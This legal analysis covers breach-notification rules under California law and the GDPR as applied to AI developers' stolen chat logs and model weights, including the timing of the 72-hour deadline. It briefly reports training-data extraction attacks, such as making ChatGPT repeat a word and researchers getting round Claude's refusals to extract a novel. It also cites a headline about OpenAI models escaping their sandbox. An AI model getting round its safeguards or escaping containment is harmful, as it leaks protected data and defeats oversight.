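# Breach notification deadlines and AI developers: what data-protection law suggests for stolen model weights and user data

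## Breach notification and the two things an AI developer can lose

Breach notification laws require an organisation that has lost control of other people's data to report the loss, and they specify whom it must tell, how soon, and what the report must contain. Every US state has such a law, and the European Union has one that covers all its member countries. These laws apply to AI developers as they do to any other business that keeps records about its users. AI developers also have trained models worth stealing, which the laws' drafters did not have in mind.

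### Why notification laws exist

A break-in at a company that keeps customer records has two victims. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, an early study of the first notification statute, distinguished the organisation whose system the attacker enters from the "data subject", the person whose details are on that system. The organisation is usually the first to know, while the data subject bears much of the harm and cannot anticipate it. A thief with a name and a Social Security number can open credit accounts under that name. According to figures Skinner collected, victims typically discovered the theft about fourteen months later and then needed about 175 hours to repair the damage. Firms had little reason to warn them, because disclosure was expensive and embarrassing, and a firm that stayed silent lost nothing unless someone traced the fraud back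 to it. Skinner wrote that merchants rarely told customers about a breach voluntarily.

In the breach that moved California to act, the careless party was the state itself. In early April 2002 (Skinner gives both the 2nd and the 5th), an attacker broke into the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held names, Social Security numbers and payroll details for all 265,000 state employees. The server was outside the centre's firewall. Staff found the intrusion on 7 May, during routine maintenance. A police task force on high-tech crime took over the investigation and told the centre to keep the breach quiet while the investigation lasted. The employees heard nothing until 21 May.

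The exposure therefore lasted nearly seven weeks, and a notification law could have shortened only the last two. For the first month or so, nobody at the centre knew there was anything to report. The time between an intrusion and its discovery is called the detection gap, and notification deadlines don't include it.

A state senator, Steve Peace, then rewrote a pending bill in response. It became California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), the first law of its kind in the country, and took effect in July 2003. Its opening findings give the reason for speed: "victims of identity theft must act quickly to minimize the damage". On this reasoning, the value of notice depends on the recipient being able to act on it. A person who hears in time can limit what the thief gets by cancelling a card or asking the credit bureaus to watch for new accounts.

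Business groups doubted even that. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, wrote to Peace in June 2002 that the bill would be costly and would neither reduce nor prevent identity theft (*California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002*, 2002). Credit card companies argued that customers did not need to know, since "zero liability" policies already protected them from fraudulent charges. Skinner answered that many of those policies depend on the cardholder spotting the bad charge within a reasonable time, which is easier for someone who knows to look.

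The other states followed over the next sixteen years. Jim Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, an analysis for the main professional association of privacy officers, names Alabama as the last, in 2018. He explains that the laws are narrow because legislators wanted to alert people to identity theft and financial fraud. They listed the data used in those crimes, such as Social Security numbers and bank account numbers with their access codes, and left out most other data. Strictly read, even the broader state laws would not cover the theft of a person's entire search history. This matters for AI companies because much of what people type to a chatbot would be of no use to an identity thief.

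The European Union started from privacy, and its *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since 2018, protects any information about an identifiable person. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, list identity theft as one of the harms a breach can do, alongside discrimination, damage to reputation and simply losing control over one's own data.

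### The five parts of a notification rule

Any notification rule, whatever it protects, has to specify what event triggers it, when the deadline starts running, who receives the report, what the report must contain, and what grounds justify a delay.

California's 2002 law required notice when someone acquired, without authorisation, unencrypted computer data that linked a person's name to one of the listed identifiers. The GDPR's definition is broader, covering any security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The GDPR does not require a report if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Dempsey counts about 30 state laws that excuse notice on similar grounds, but California's is not one of them.

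A notification deadline could run from the intrusion, the first suspicion, or some later point of certainty. California's runs from discovery. The GDPR's runs from when the organisation becomes "aware" of the breach, and allows 72 hours, where feasible, to report it to the regulator. For many years most American laws set no fixed number of days. California's 2002 statute required notice "in the most expedient time possible". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a consumer group's survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, found that only 20 of the 51 set a number of days for telling consumers, between 30 and 60. California joined them this January with a limit of 30. Of the California notifications from 2020 to 2025 for which the group had the dates needed to check, only about 10% would have met that limit.

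The original California law prescribed how to send a notice (by post, by e-mail or, in large cases, through the media) but left the wording to the sender. Santa Clara County's *Privacy and identity theft* summarises a 2011 amendment that required the core content to be in plain language. The GDPR calls for the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records, a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures taken or proposed. Few organisations know all this on the third day, so the regulation lets them report what they know first and the rest later, "without undue further delay". The wording can also matter later, as when the notice Quora sent after its 2018 breach of about 100 million accounts figured in a lawsuit against the company.

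The interests conflict most over delay. California lets the police delay a notice that would impede a criminal investigation, and the task force in the Teale case did so before any statute allowed it. California also allows time to determine the scope of the breach and restore the system. The GDPR lets an organisation report late to the regulator if it gives its reasons. Under the GDPR's recitals, the need to stop a continuing breach may justify more time before notifying individuals, but an immediate risk of damage calls for a prompt warning.

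### Three recipients

A breach report can go to a regulator who keeps it confidential, to the people the breach affects, or to the public. The choice of recipient determines what the report can accomplish.

California's breach law at first required notice only to the affected people. Under the GDPR, an organisation reports first to the supervisory authority, the public body that enforces data-protection law in each EU member country. It must also tell the affected people when the breach is likely to put them at high risk, with some exceptions, such as when encryption has made the stolen data unreadable. The supervisory authority can order an organisation that has stayed silent to tell the people affected. One benefit of a confidential report is that someone other than the breached company gets to judge how serious the breach is.

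According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 36 American states now also require breaches to be reported to the attorney general or another agency, and 21 publish reports in a searchable portal. The group objects that states which collect reports but keep them confidential protect the breached firms and leave consumers uninformed. It has a stake in publication because it has kept a public database of breaches since 2005. The same objection applies to banks, which report security incidents to federal regulators that do not publish them.

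Breach laws mostly use public notice as a substitute for notifying people individually. Under California's 2002 law, if individual notices would cost a firm more than $250,000 or have to reach more than 500,000 people, it could instead send e-mails, post the news on its website and inform the major statewide media. The GDPR has a similar provision for cases where individual notice would take disproportionate effort. One drawback of public notice is that, unlike a confidential report, it also reaches attackers. Skinner records that critics of the California bill complained it would give hackers the notoriety they wanted.

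An incident report to one recipient may not reach the others. Under California's law on the most capable AI models, in force since January, incident reports go to the governor's emergency services office. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July 2026 account from the public broadcaster KQED, stressed that this is not the same as reporting to the public.

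### Interaction logs

Interaction logs, or chat logs, are stored records of what users typed to an AI system and what it answered. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video among the personal data the company collects, along with data from other services the user has connected. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. Deletion then takes up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a security concern requires the company to keep them.

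The theft of a chat log hurts the person who typed it, and possibly people she wrote about, such as a patient, an employee or a former husband. A user who hears of the theft in time can change a password she pasted into a chat and be suspicious of e-mails that contain private details about her, but she cannot change her medical history. The theory behind the California statute therefore applies only partly to chat logs, because notice lets users take precautions against fraud and blackmail but does little about the fact that a stranger has read the conversation.

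Under the GDPR, who has to send that notice depends on whether a company is a controller or a processor. The controller decides why and how personal data is used, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. One AI company can be both. For people in the European Economic Area who use ChatGPT on their own account, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the controller. For business customers, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes the company a processor. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for its workplace product, Claude for Work, where the customer is the controller of whatever its staff submit, including conversation history.

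Suppose a thief copies conversations from a developer's servers, some typed by private users and some by an insurance firm's staff. The developer is the controller for the private users' conversations, so it reports to the supervisory authority itself and, if the risk is high, writes to the users. For the insurer's conversations, the developer must tell the insurer without undue delay. The insurer, as controller, then has to deal with the regulator and with its own staff and clients. California has divided these duties similarly since 2002, when it required a business that keeps data it does not own to alert the owner immediately. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that the amended law gives the owner 30 days from that alert to tell the individuals.

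### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They encode what it can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call them a discrete digital artifact, in contrast to the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. A thief can steal weights like any other file, though for the leading models of 2024 they ran to terabytes.

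Model weights are worth stealing because using a stolen model takes far fewer resources than building a comparable one, according to the research organisation RAND (2024). Building one from scratch takes data, research and an enormous amount of computing. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen model, a thief needs enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which it may be possible to work out from the weights themselves.

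When model weights are stolen, the developer loses its investment and its lead over competitors, but other people may lose more. A company that serves a model through its own website can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a stolen copy. RAND therefore treats the security of weights as a matter of public safety and possibly national security, and mentions misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology as a concern. No one can list in advance the people the thief or the thief's customers will use the model against, and many of them will never have had an account with the developer.

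A developer cannot undo the loss of its model weights, because the stolen copy keeps working. A stolen card number or password, by contrast, becomes worthless once the bank reissues the card or the user changes the password. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

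The old reason for notification laws applies fairly strongly here, since the developer will probably know about a breach first and outsiders bear much of the risk. The rest of these laws assumes that the organisation has a list of identifiable people, each of whom can do something useful once told. A company that has lost chat logs more or less has such a list, but one that has lost its weights has nobody in particular to notify and no obvious advice to give. Do rules written for stolen personal records fit these two losses, and if they fit one better than the other, which of the five parts would have to change?

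## When a theft counts as a personal data breach

A notification rule has five parts, and the triggering event comes first because an organisation has no duty to report without one. In Europe, the trigger depends on whether the lost material relates to identifiable people. In the American states, it depends on whether the material includes a type of data listed in the state's law. Legislators wrote both tests with customer records in mind, and the tests give odd results when the stolen file is an AI model.

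### The GDPR's definition and its two thresholds

Article 4(12) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines a personal data breach to include accidents as well as crimes. An employee who e-mails a customer file to the wrong address causes a breach, and so does an intruder who reads the file without copying it.

The regulation defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural person", which excludes companies, and a recital excludes the dead. A person is identifiable even if someone could pick them out only indirectly, from an online identifier or a combination of facts about them. The information need not be sensitive, so a person's taste in music counts if someone can link it to them.

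How much a controller has to do depends on the risk to people: it reports to the supervisory authority unless a risk is unlikely, and it also warns the people affected if the risk is high. The controller makes that judgement itself, and has to be able to demonstrate that a risk was unlikely. It must also keep a record of the breaches that it need not report, so that the authority can check later. (The European Commission has proposed requiring a report to the authority only when the risk is high, according to McDermott's *EU proposes sweeping reforms to the GDPR* (2025), a law firm's analysis.)

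The controller also does not have to tell people about a breach if action it takes afterwards makes the high risk unlikely to materialise. A company that remotely wipes a lost laptop before anyone opens it may qualify. The exemption is of little use to a developer whose files a thief has copied, because the developer has no control over the copy.

### What American state laws list

California's Civil Code, for example, lists two forms of personal information (FindLaw's text, current to January 2025). One is a username or e-mail address together with the password or security answer that would open an online account. The other is a person's name together with at least one of the following: a Social Security number or another government identity number, a financial account or card number with any code needed to use it, medical information, health insurance information, biometric data used to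 authenticate someone, records from number-plate readers, or genetic data.

Suppose a thief copies a year of one woman's conversations with a chatbot, along with the account record that contains her name. In those conversations she pasted in a tax form with her Social Security number, described her depression, uploaded DNA test results and asked for help with a rejected health insurance claim. Any one of these brings the theft under the statute. She also wrote that she planned to leave her husband, asked whether her brother could be deported, drafted a complaint about her manager and worked out how to pay her debts. The statute's list includes none of this, nor does it include a photograph of her face unless the company used or stored it for facial recognition. Under the GDPR, all of it is personal data because it relates to a woman the developer can identify.

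She would get a notice in California because of the listed items. But the notice has to specify only the types of "personal information" involved, as the statute narrowly defines that term, so it could mention her Social Security number and medical information and leave out her marriage.

Medical information is probably the item that will most often bring chat logs under the statute, but its definition is a little unclear. It covers a person's medical history, the state of her body or mind, and "medical treatment or diagnosis by a health care professional". If "by a health care professional" applies to the whole list, a user's own account of her depression does not count. On the more natural reading, it applies only to treatment and diagnosis, so her account does count.

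The list is also usually harder to apply to chat logs than to the records of a shop or a bank. A bank keeps Social Security numbers in a database column and knows whose they are, but in chat logs the listed items are scattered through free text, in whatever form the user typed them. A developer would have to search every stolen conversation for identity numbers and diagnoses to find out which Californians it must notify, or else notify everybody.

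California's trigger is also narrower than the GDPR's because someone must have acquired the data, not just accessed it. Encrypted data counts only if the thief probably has the key. But California has no risk threshold, so the company must give notice once a thief has a name and a listed item, however small the likely harm.

### Whether model weights contain personal data

A chat log records what somebody wrote, whereas model weights are numbers, and nobody can find a person's address just by looking at them. European data-protection authorities have disagreed about whether this means weights contain no personal data.

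The data-protection authority in Hamburg argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, many of them smaller than a word, and the model learns how tokens relate to one another. The authority argued that a fragment of a name carries no information about anybody, and that training leaves only statistical relations among such fragments. In its view, when a model produces a true sentence about a real person, the personal data is in the output. It also doubted that the known methods of extracting training text were practical enough to change this analysis. It concluded that merely storing a model is not processing personal data. By the same reasoning, someone who steals a model does not obtain personal data.

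That December the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities of all EU countries sit, took a different view. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Even though the information exists there only as mathematical relationships that only a machine can read, it can still relate to a person. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

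A model passes the authorities' test only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it, intentionally or not, by querying the model. Authorities have to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or by others, including unintended third parties who get access to the model. Some models clearly fail, and the EDPB gives the example of one fine-tuned on recordings of a single person to imitate that person's voice.

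Hamburg's argument rests mainly on the form in which a model holds information, while the EDPB's rests mainly on what someone can extract from it. Extraction experiments show how much information can be extracted, but they don't establish which approach is legally right.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues, 2023), which the EDPB cites, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it start reciting its training text. About $200 of queries recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Roughly 17% of the outputs tested contained memorised details that could identify someone, such as names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

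More recent experiments have used books, where researchers can check the output against the original. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested models whose weights are public. They gave each model successive short passages from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue each one with exactly the next 50 tokens. Most models had memorised little of most books, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had a more than even chance of reproducing such passages for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel.

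*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models through their developers' services. The results depended heavily on each service's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of the same novel after the researchers got round its refusals, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced about 4% and then refused to continue. Someone who has stolen the weights does not have to go through a service and can calculate probabilities as Cooper and colleagues did in the earlier study.

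Books are an imperfect proxy for personal data. A famous novel appears many times in the training text, in whole or in quotation, which makes memorisation much more likely, while a private person's phone number may appear only once. The book experiments show that weights can hold long texts almost word for word, but they don't measure how many ordinary people's details a thief could recover.

A German court has already addressed the argument about form, though under copyright law. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the lyrics existed there only as probabilities spread across the parameters. The ruling does not interpret the GDPR, but it makes it harder to argue, at least in Germany, that a model cannot contain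 a text merely because no one can point to where it is stored.

Inferences are harder to classify than verbatim text. A model may, for instance, correctly guess a man's politics from his job and his town. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) contain a test for whether such a guess depends on the man's own data. The test compares two outputs of the process meant to anonymise the data: one from the full dataset, and one from the same dataset with everything about one man, John Smith, removed. If the guess about Smith works equally well from both outputs, it came from facts about people like him, and the first output reveals nothing that his own records contributed. If the guess works only from the first output, that output relates to Smith.

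For a language model, process A is training. To apply the test, a developer would have to retrain the whole model without Smith's data, then do the same for the next person. Nobody will do this at tens of millions of dollars a run. Where the comparison is impossible, the guidelines accept other evidence, such as showing that general knowledge would have supported the same guess. A developer's claim that its weights are anonymous will therefore rest in practice on indirect evidence, which a supervisory authority may not accept.

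### Data that only one holder can link to a person

The Court of Justice of the European Union added a complication in September 2025, when it ruled in EDPS v SRB that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes that only it could trace back to them, and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had never told the commenters about Deloitte.

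The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The data may be anonymous in the hands of a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that anonymity is no longer a property of the data itself. But the SRB still lost on the duty to inform, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

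If a developer can match the codes in its stolen chat logs to users, it probably cannot use the ruling to argue that a thief who cannot identify those users has taken no personal data. On the EDPB's reading, a controller that makes data anonymous for a recipient, but not for itself, still owes all its GDPR duties for that data.

The question is harder when neither the developer nor an honest recipient could identify anybody. The Court has said that a method of identification does not count if the law forbids it and nobody is likely to use it in practice. The EDPB adds that this assumes the law actually restrains the people involved, and that the abilities of cybercriminals may also matter. In one of its examples, a media company shares data stripped of identifying details with a public authority and keeps those details on poorly protected servers. The data is anonymous for the authority,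 which obeys the law, but not for intruders who could intercept it and then break into the servers to get the identifying details.

### Three thefts under both systems

If a thief copies only the weights of a general-purpose chatbot model, the developer has to ask whether the model was anonymous under the GDPR. The developer may have decided before the theft that it was, partly because its service blocks requests for private details, but the thief runs the model without those blocks. Under the draft guidelines, a security incident can lead to a reassessment of anonymity, and the organisation then has to work out whether it must notify the authority or individuals.

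If personal data is recoverable from the stolen weights, the theft is a personal data breach, but the developer may still not have to report it. Much of the data such a model has memorised was already on the public web, and a thief could find somebody's address more easily by other means. The developer could therefore reasonably argue that the theft is unlikely to put the people in the training data at risk.

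Article 33 ties the reporting duty to risks to "natural persons", without limiting these to the people whose data has leaked. One could argue that if the weights contain any personal data, the developer must report the theft to the authority because of what the thief might do to anybody with the model. The recitals count against this reading, since their examples of harm, such as identity theft, discrimination and loss of control over one's data, all concern the person whose data it is. Article 34 also counts against it, because the warning it requires goes to data subjects. For a model trained on the web, these would be an unknown share of everyone ever mentioned online, and the developer could reach them only through a public announcement.

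In California, the developer would very probably not have to notify anyone. The duty is to notify particular residents when a thief has probably acquired their names and other details listed in the statute, and nobody can draw up a list of such residents from a file of weights. The weights do not count as encrypted, though, because the statute defines encrypted data as data that a security technology has made unreadable.

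A thief may also take the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular task. If that data consists of ten thousand patient letters from a hospital, the theft is a personal data breach whatever the weights contain. The risk to the patients is likely to be high, so both they and the authority would have to be told. A developer working on the hospital's instructions is a processor and has to alert the hospital, which then notifies the authority and the patients. California's statute also applies, because the letters combine names with medical information.

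All these duties concern the letters, and a developer could complete the report to the supervisory authority without discussing what the thief can do with the model. If the fine-tuning data had been invented exercises with no real people in them, the theft might have created no duty under either system, even though the thief would have had an equally capable model.

The remaining case is chat logs from which the developer has removed names and account numbers. If the developer keeps a separate table linking each log to an account, the logs are pseudonymised under the GDPR and are still personal data for the developer. Their theft is a breach even if the thief did not get the table. But if the thief has no realistic way of working out who the users are, the developer may be able to show that a risk to them is unlikely, and then it only has to record the breach internally.

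Even if the developer destroyed the table, the conversations may still identify people. The EDPB gives the example of a street on which many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. A record is more likely to be unique the more facts it contains, and a year of questions about one woman's job, town, illness and children contains far more than two. The draft guidelines also discourage controllers from assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify her. Even if most users cannot be identified, the whole collection counts as containing personal data unless the developer handles the identifiable logs separately.

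California's law differs again, because the types of data it lists count only in combination with a name or a set of login details. The statute does not cover a stolen log that describes the same woman's illness in detail but does not name her, even if her neighbours would recognise her from it. It does cover the log if she signed one of the letters she asked the chatbot to correct, since her surname and initial are enough.

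### What the definitions leave out

Both systems cover stolen chat logs fairly well, though California's focus on fraud leaves gaps that the GDPR does not have. They cover stolen weights largely by accident. RAND's concern was that a stolen model could be misused in cybersecurity and biotechnology, which depends on the model's abilities, and neither definition refers to those. The theft of a model that could help someone break into hospital networks is a personal data breach only if the model has also memorised personal data.

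Breach rules can require a developer to report a less serious theft but not a more serious one. The EDPB suggests that a developer can support a claim that its model is anonymous by collecting less personal data, making the people in that data harder to identify, and showing that the model resists attempts at extraction. These are sensible precautions, and each makes it less likely that the theft of the finished model would count as a breach. A developer that took all of them successfully could lose its most capable model to a foreign intelligence service without having to report the theft to the data-protection authority. A small studio that lost a model fine-tuned to imitate one actor's voice would have suffered a personal data breach, and would probably have to tell both the authority and the actor.

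## The 72-hour deadline and when it starts to run

If a theft counts as a personal data breach and may put people at risk, the GDPR requires the controller to report it to the supervisory authority within 72 hours. It is harder to say when the 72 hours start. Regulators fined Twitter in 2020 and Booking.com in 2021 for reporting breaches late. Both disputes were about when the company should have started counting, since everyone agreed on the day it had sent its report.

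### What Article 33 requires

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to report a breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The 72 hours are an outer limit. A controller that finishes its report after 10 hours but holds it until hour 70 has arguably delayed without good reason, even though it met the deadline. The words "where feasible" allow a later report if the controller explains the delay.

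Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred before it alerts the controller, which then assesses the risk to people. A developer that runs a chatbot for ten thousand companies and loses their staff's conversations therefore has to inform each company. Each then has its own 72 hours to report the breach, though some may decide that they need not.

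The 72 hours start when the company, as controller, hears about the breach from the developer, its processor. The first draft of the guidelines, in October 2017, would have treated a controller as aware as soon as its processor was. Under the final text, a slow processor postpones the controller's deadline. The GDPR sets no number of hours for the processor to report a breach, and the EDPB recommends that the two companies' contract require early notice.

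The first report can be incomplete because Article 33 permits phased notification. If the controller later finds that nobody took any personal data, it can tell the authority so, and the EDPB attaches no penalty to the false alarm.

The controller's internal record of breaches must cover the facts, the effects and the controller's response, and the authority can use it to work out what the controller knew and when.

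The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A late report often draws the authority's attention to weak security, for which it can fine the company separately.

### What it means to be aware

The GDPR does not define awareness. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before then, the controller may briefly investigate whether a breach has happened, and the 72 hours do not run during this investigation.

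The EDPB's guidelines give the controller a short period to check a possible breach but don't specify its length. A respondent to the public consultation asked whether "short" meant a day, a week or a month, and the EDPB left the passage unchanged. It expects the controller to start checking as soon as possible and, except in unusual cases, to finish soon after the first alert. The check only needs to establish whether there was a breach, and the detailed investigation can come later.

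The controller also does not have to finish assessing the risk before it reports. The law firm Wyrick Robbins drew this lesson from a separate set of EDPB guidelines on sample breaches. Its *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* warns clients that they probably cannot delay the deadline by arguing about when they became aware of a breach.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller loses a USB stick containing unencrypted personal data. The controller becomes aware of the breach when it realises the stick is missing, even if it never learns whether anyone read the files, because it has lost control of the data either way. Theft by copying is harder to recognise because the originals stay in place. A developer whose chat logs are copied has to infer the theft from traffic records, a ransom demand, or a stranger who turns up with the data.

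The certainty must also concern personal data. Suppose a developer knows by midnight that someone has copied its newest model, but does not know whether the intruder also reached the chat logs. However valuable the model is, the developer may not yet be aware of a personal data breach, and the 72 hours may not have started. The model itself might contain personal data, but finding out depends on extraction tests that nobody can run properly over a weekend. A developer that ran those tests before releasing the model can decide quickly. One that never ran them could plead uncertainty, but the authority would probably ask why it had not checked.

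There is a sensible case for a standard of reasonable certainty. Large companies receive security alerts all day, most of them harmless, and an authority that received a report of each one could not pick out the serious ones. One objection is that the standard favours companies that investigate slowly or not at all. The EDPB answers that the GDPR also obliges controllers to have the technical means to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place. A controller that fails to act on an alert in good time may therefore have failed in its duty to notify, even if it reports within 72 hours of confirming the breach.

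None of this shortens the detection gap for a company that has reasonable monitoring and still misses an intrusion.

### An alert on a Friday evening

Suppose a monitoring system at a chatbot company flags a large transfer from a server that stores user conversations at 21:40 on Friday 20 November 2026. The engineer on call starts checking at once, because the transfer could be a misconfigured backup. At 14:20 on Saturday she finds that the files contain European users' conversations and went to an address nobody at the company recognises.

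The company became aware at 14:20 on Saturday. To count the hours, the EDPB refers to a 1971 EU regulation on time limits, which leaves out the hour in which the event falls. The 72 hours therefore run from 15:00 on Saturday to 15:00 on Tuesday 24 November. Weekend hours count, so the company has one full working day and part of another. It might send a short first report on Monday, with a rough number of users and the name of someone the authority can call, and add to it over the following weeks.

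The 72 hours can also end on a weekend. If the engineer had confirmed the theft at 18:20 on Thursday the 19th, the period would have ended at 19:00 on Sunday. The 1971 regulation moves a deadline that falls on a Sunday to the next working day, but not when the period is stated in hours. It also requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. Lawyers can argue from this that the company has until Monday, but relying on that argument would be unwise, because the duty to avoid undue delay applies anyway and a first report can be brief.

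Suppose instead that nobody looks at Friday's alert until Monday, and the company confirms the theft at 11:30 on Tuesday. Counting from that confirmation, it would have until noon on Friday the 27th. But a supervisory authority could reply that a prompt check would have confirmed the theft on Saturday, as it did in the first example. The deadline would then have passed on Tuesday afternoon, three and a half hours after the company thought the 72 hours had begun.

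### Twitter and Booking.com

A fault in Twitter's Android app could make a user's protected posts public when the user changed the e-mail address on their account. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervised Twitter because the company's European business was based in Dublin. According to the Commission's decision, the fault affected 88,726 users in Europe from September 2017 to January 2019, the period that Twitter could trace.

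An outside researcher reported the fault through Twitter's bug bounty programme on 26 December 2018. The report reached Twitter's American parent company over the holidays, and security staff there assessed it on 2 January 2019. The company's lawyers decided on 3 January to treat it as an incident. Staff opened an incident ticket on 4 January but mistakenly left the data protection officer off it. The Dublin company, which was the controller, learned of the incident on 7 January and notified the Commission on 8 January.

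Twitter maintained that it reported the breach a day after the controller became aware of it. The Commission treated the American parent as the Dublin company's processor and held that the Dublin company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, which made the report about two days late. The Dublin company could not rely on a breakdown in its own arrangements with the parent to postpone the deadline. The Commission also found Twitter's records too poor to verify whether the company had complied. In December 2020 it fined Twitter €450,000.

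The decision qualifies the EDPB's rule that a controller becomes aware of a breach when its processor reports it. The rule holds if the processor follows a working procedure, but if the procedure fails, the authority can ask when the processor should have told the controller.

This matters for AI developers with the same structure, such as OpenAI, which has an Irish subsidiary and a parent company in San Francisco. If an American security team discovered a theft of European users' conversations and did not tell the Irish subsidiary for a week, the subsidiary would have trouble arguing that its 72 hours began only when it was told.

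Criminals telephoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and persuaded them to give up their login details for Booking.com's system. The criminals gained access to the data of 4,109 customers, including the credit card details of 283 and the card security codes of 97 of those.

A hotel alerted Booking.com in January 2019 that someone was approaching its guests with details of their reservations. The Dutch data protection authority found that the company had enough information by 13 January to count as aware, so its report was due on the 16th. Booking.com told the affected customers on 4 February and the authority on 7 February, 22 days late. The company said it became aware only in early February, after its security team had investigated. The authority rejected that date because employees who received the earlier warnings should have passed them to the security team at once. It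 fined Booking.com €475,000, and the company did not contest the decision.

The fines were almost equal although one report was two days late and the other 22, so lateness alone did not determine the amount. Both were small for companies of that size. The Irish Commission could have fined Twitter about $60 million, but its draft decision proposed no more than $300,000. Authorities in other countries objected, and the EDPB told the Commission to raise the fine. The final amount was still under 1% of the maximum. With fines this small, bad publicity, lawsuits and the risk of closer scrutiny of the company's security may be stronger incentives to report on time.

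The authority did not need to show in either case that anyone had hidden the breach. The warnings had reached employees who did not recognise them or did not pass them on. An AI company faces the same risk when a user complains to customer support that someone has quoted her own conversation back to her.

### The Digital Omnibus

The 72-hour rule may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a controller would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report to the authority, and would have to report only breaches that carry a higher risk. The Commission also proposed a common template and a single entry point for reports. A company would report an incident there once, and the system would forward the report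 to every authority entitled to it.

In the Friday alert example, the longer deadline would make the report due at 15:00 on Wednesday instead of 15:00 on Tuesday. It would not change what awareness means, so the arguments in the Twitter and Booking.com cases would be resolved the same way.

The higher threshold would change much more. Controllers must now warn the people affected only when the risk to them is likely to be high, and the Omnibus would apply the same test to reports to the authority. A controller that judged the risk to be moderate would then not have to inform either, and no outsider would routinely review that judgement.

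The change would let authorities spend less time on misdirected e-mails and more on serious breaches. Some check would remain, because the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, still requires the controller to document every breach and assess its risk. The EDPB would also publish a list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to put people at high risk, and review it at least every three years. But an authority can inspect a company's records only if it has some reason to ask for them, and until now the breach report has often been that reason.

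Under the bill, a theft of chat logs from many users would probably still require a report, because some of those conversations will be about illness, debts or a marriage. A line about chatbot conversations in the EDPB's list could settle the point. If weights were stolen, the developer would find it even easier to argue that the people in its training data are not at high risk than that they are at little risk, so the bill would remove most of the small duty developers now have to report such thefts.

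In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the bill's higher threshold and longer deadline as a way to reduce paperwork without weakening protection. Their main objection was to the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The definition also affects breach reports, since there is nothing to report if the stolen data is not personal.

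The drafts in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, kept the 72-hour deadline until June 2026. The country chairing the talks explained in a note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that if only high-risk breaches are reportable, every report concerns a serious breach and the authority should hear about it early. The chair still moved to 96 hours because several governments wanted a more ambitious simplification. The note gives no evidence that companies need the extra day. It also records that many governments complained about the lack of an impact assessment for the bill as a whole.

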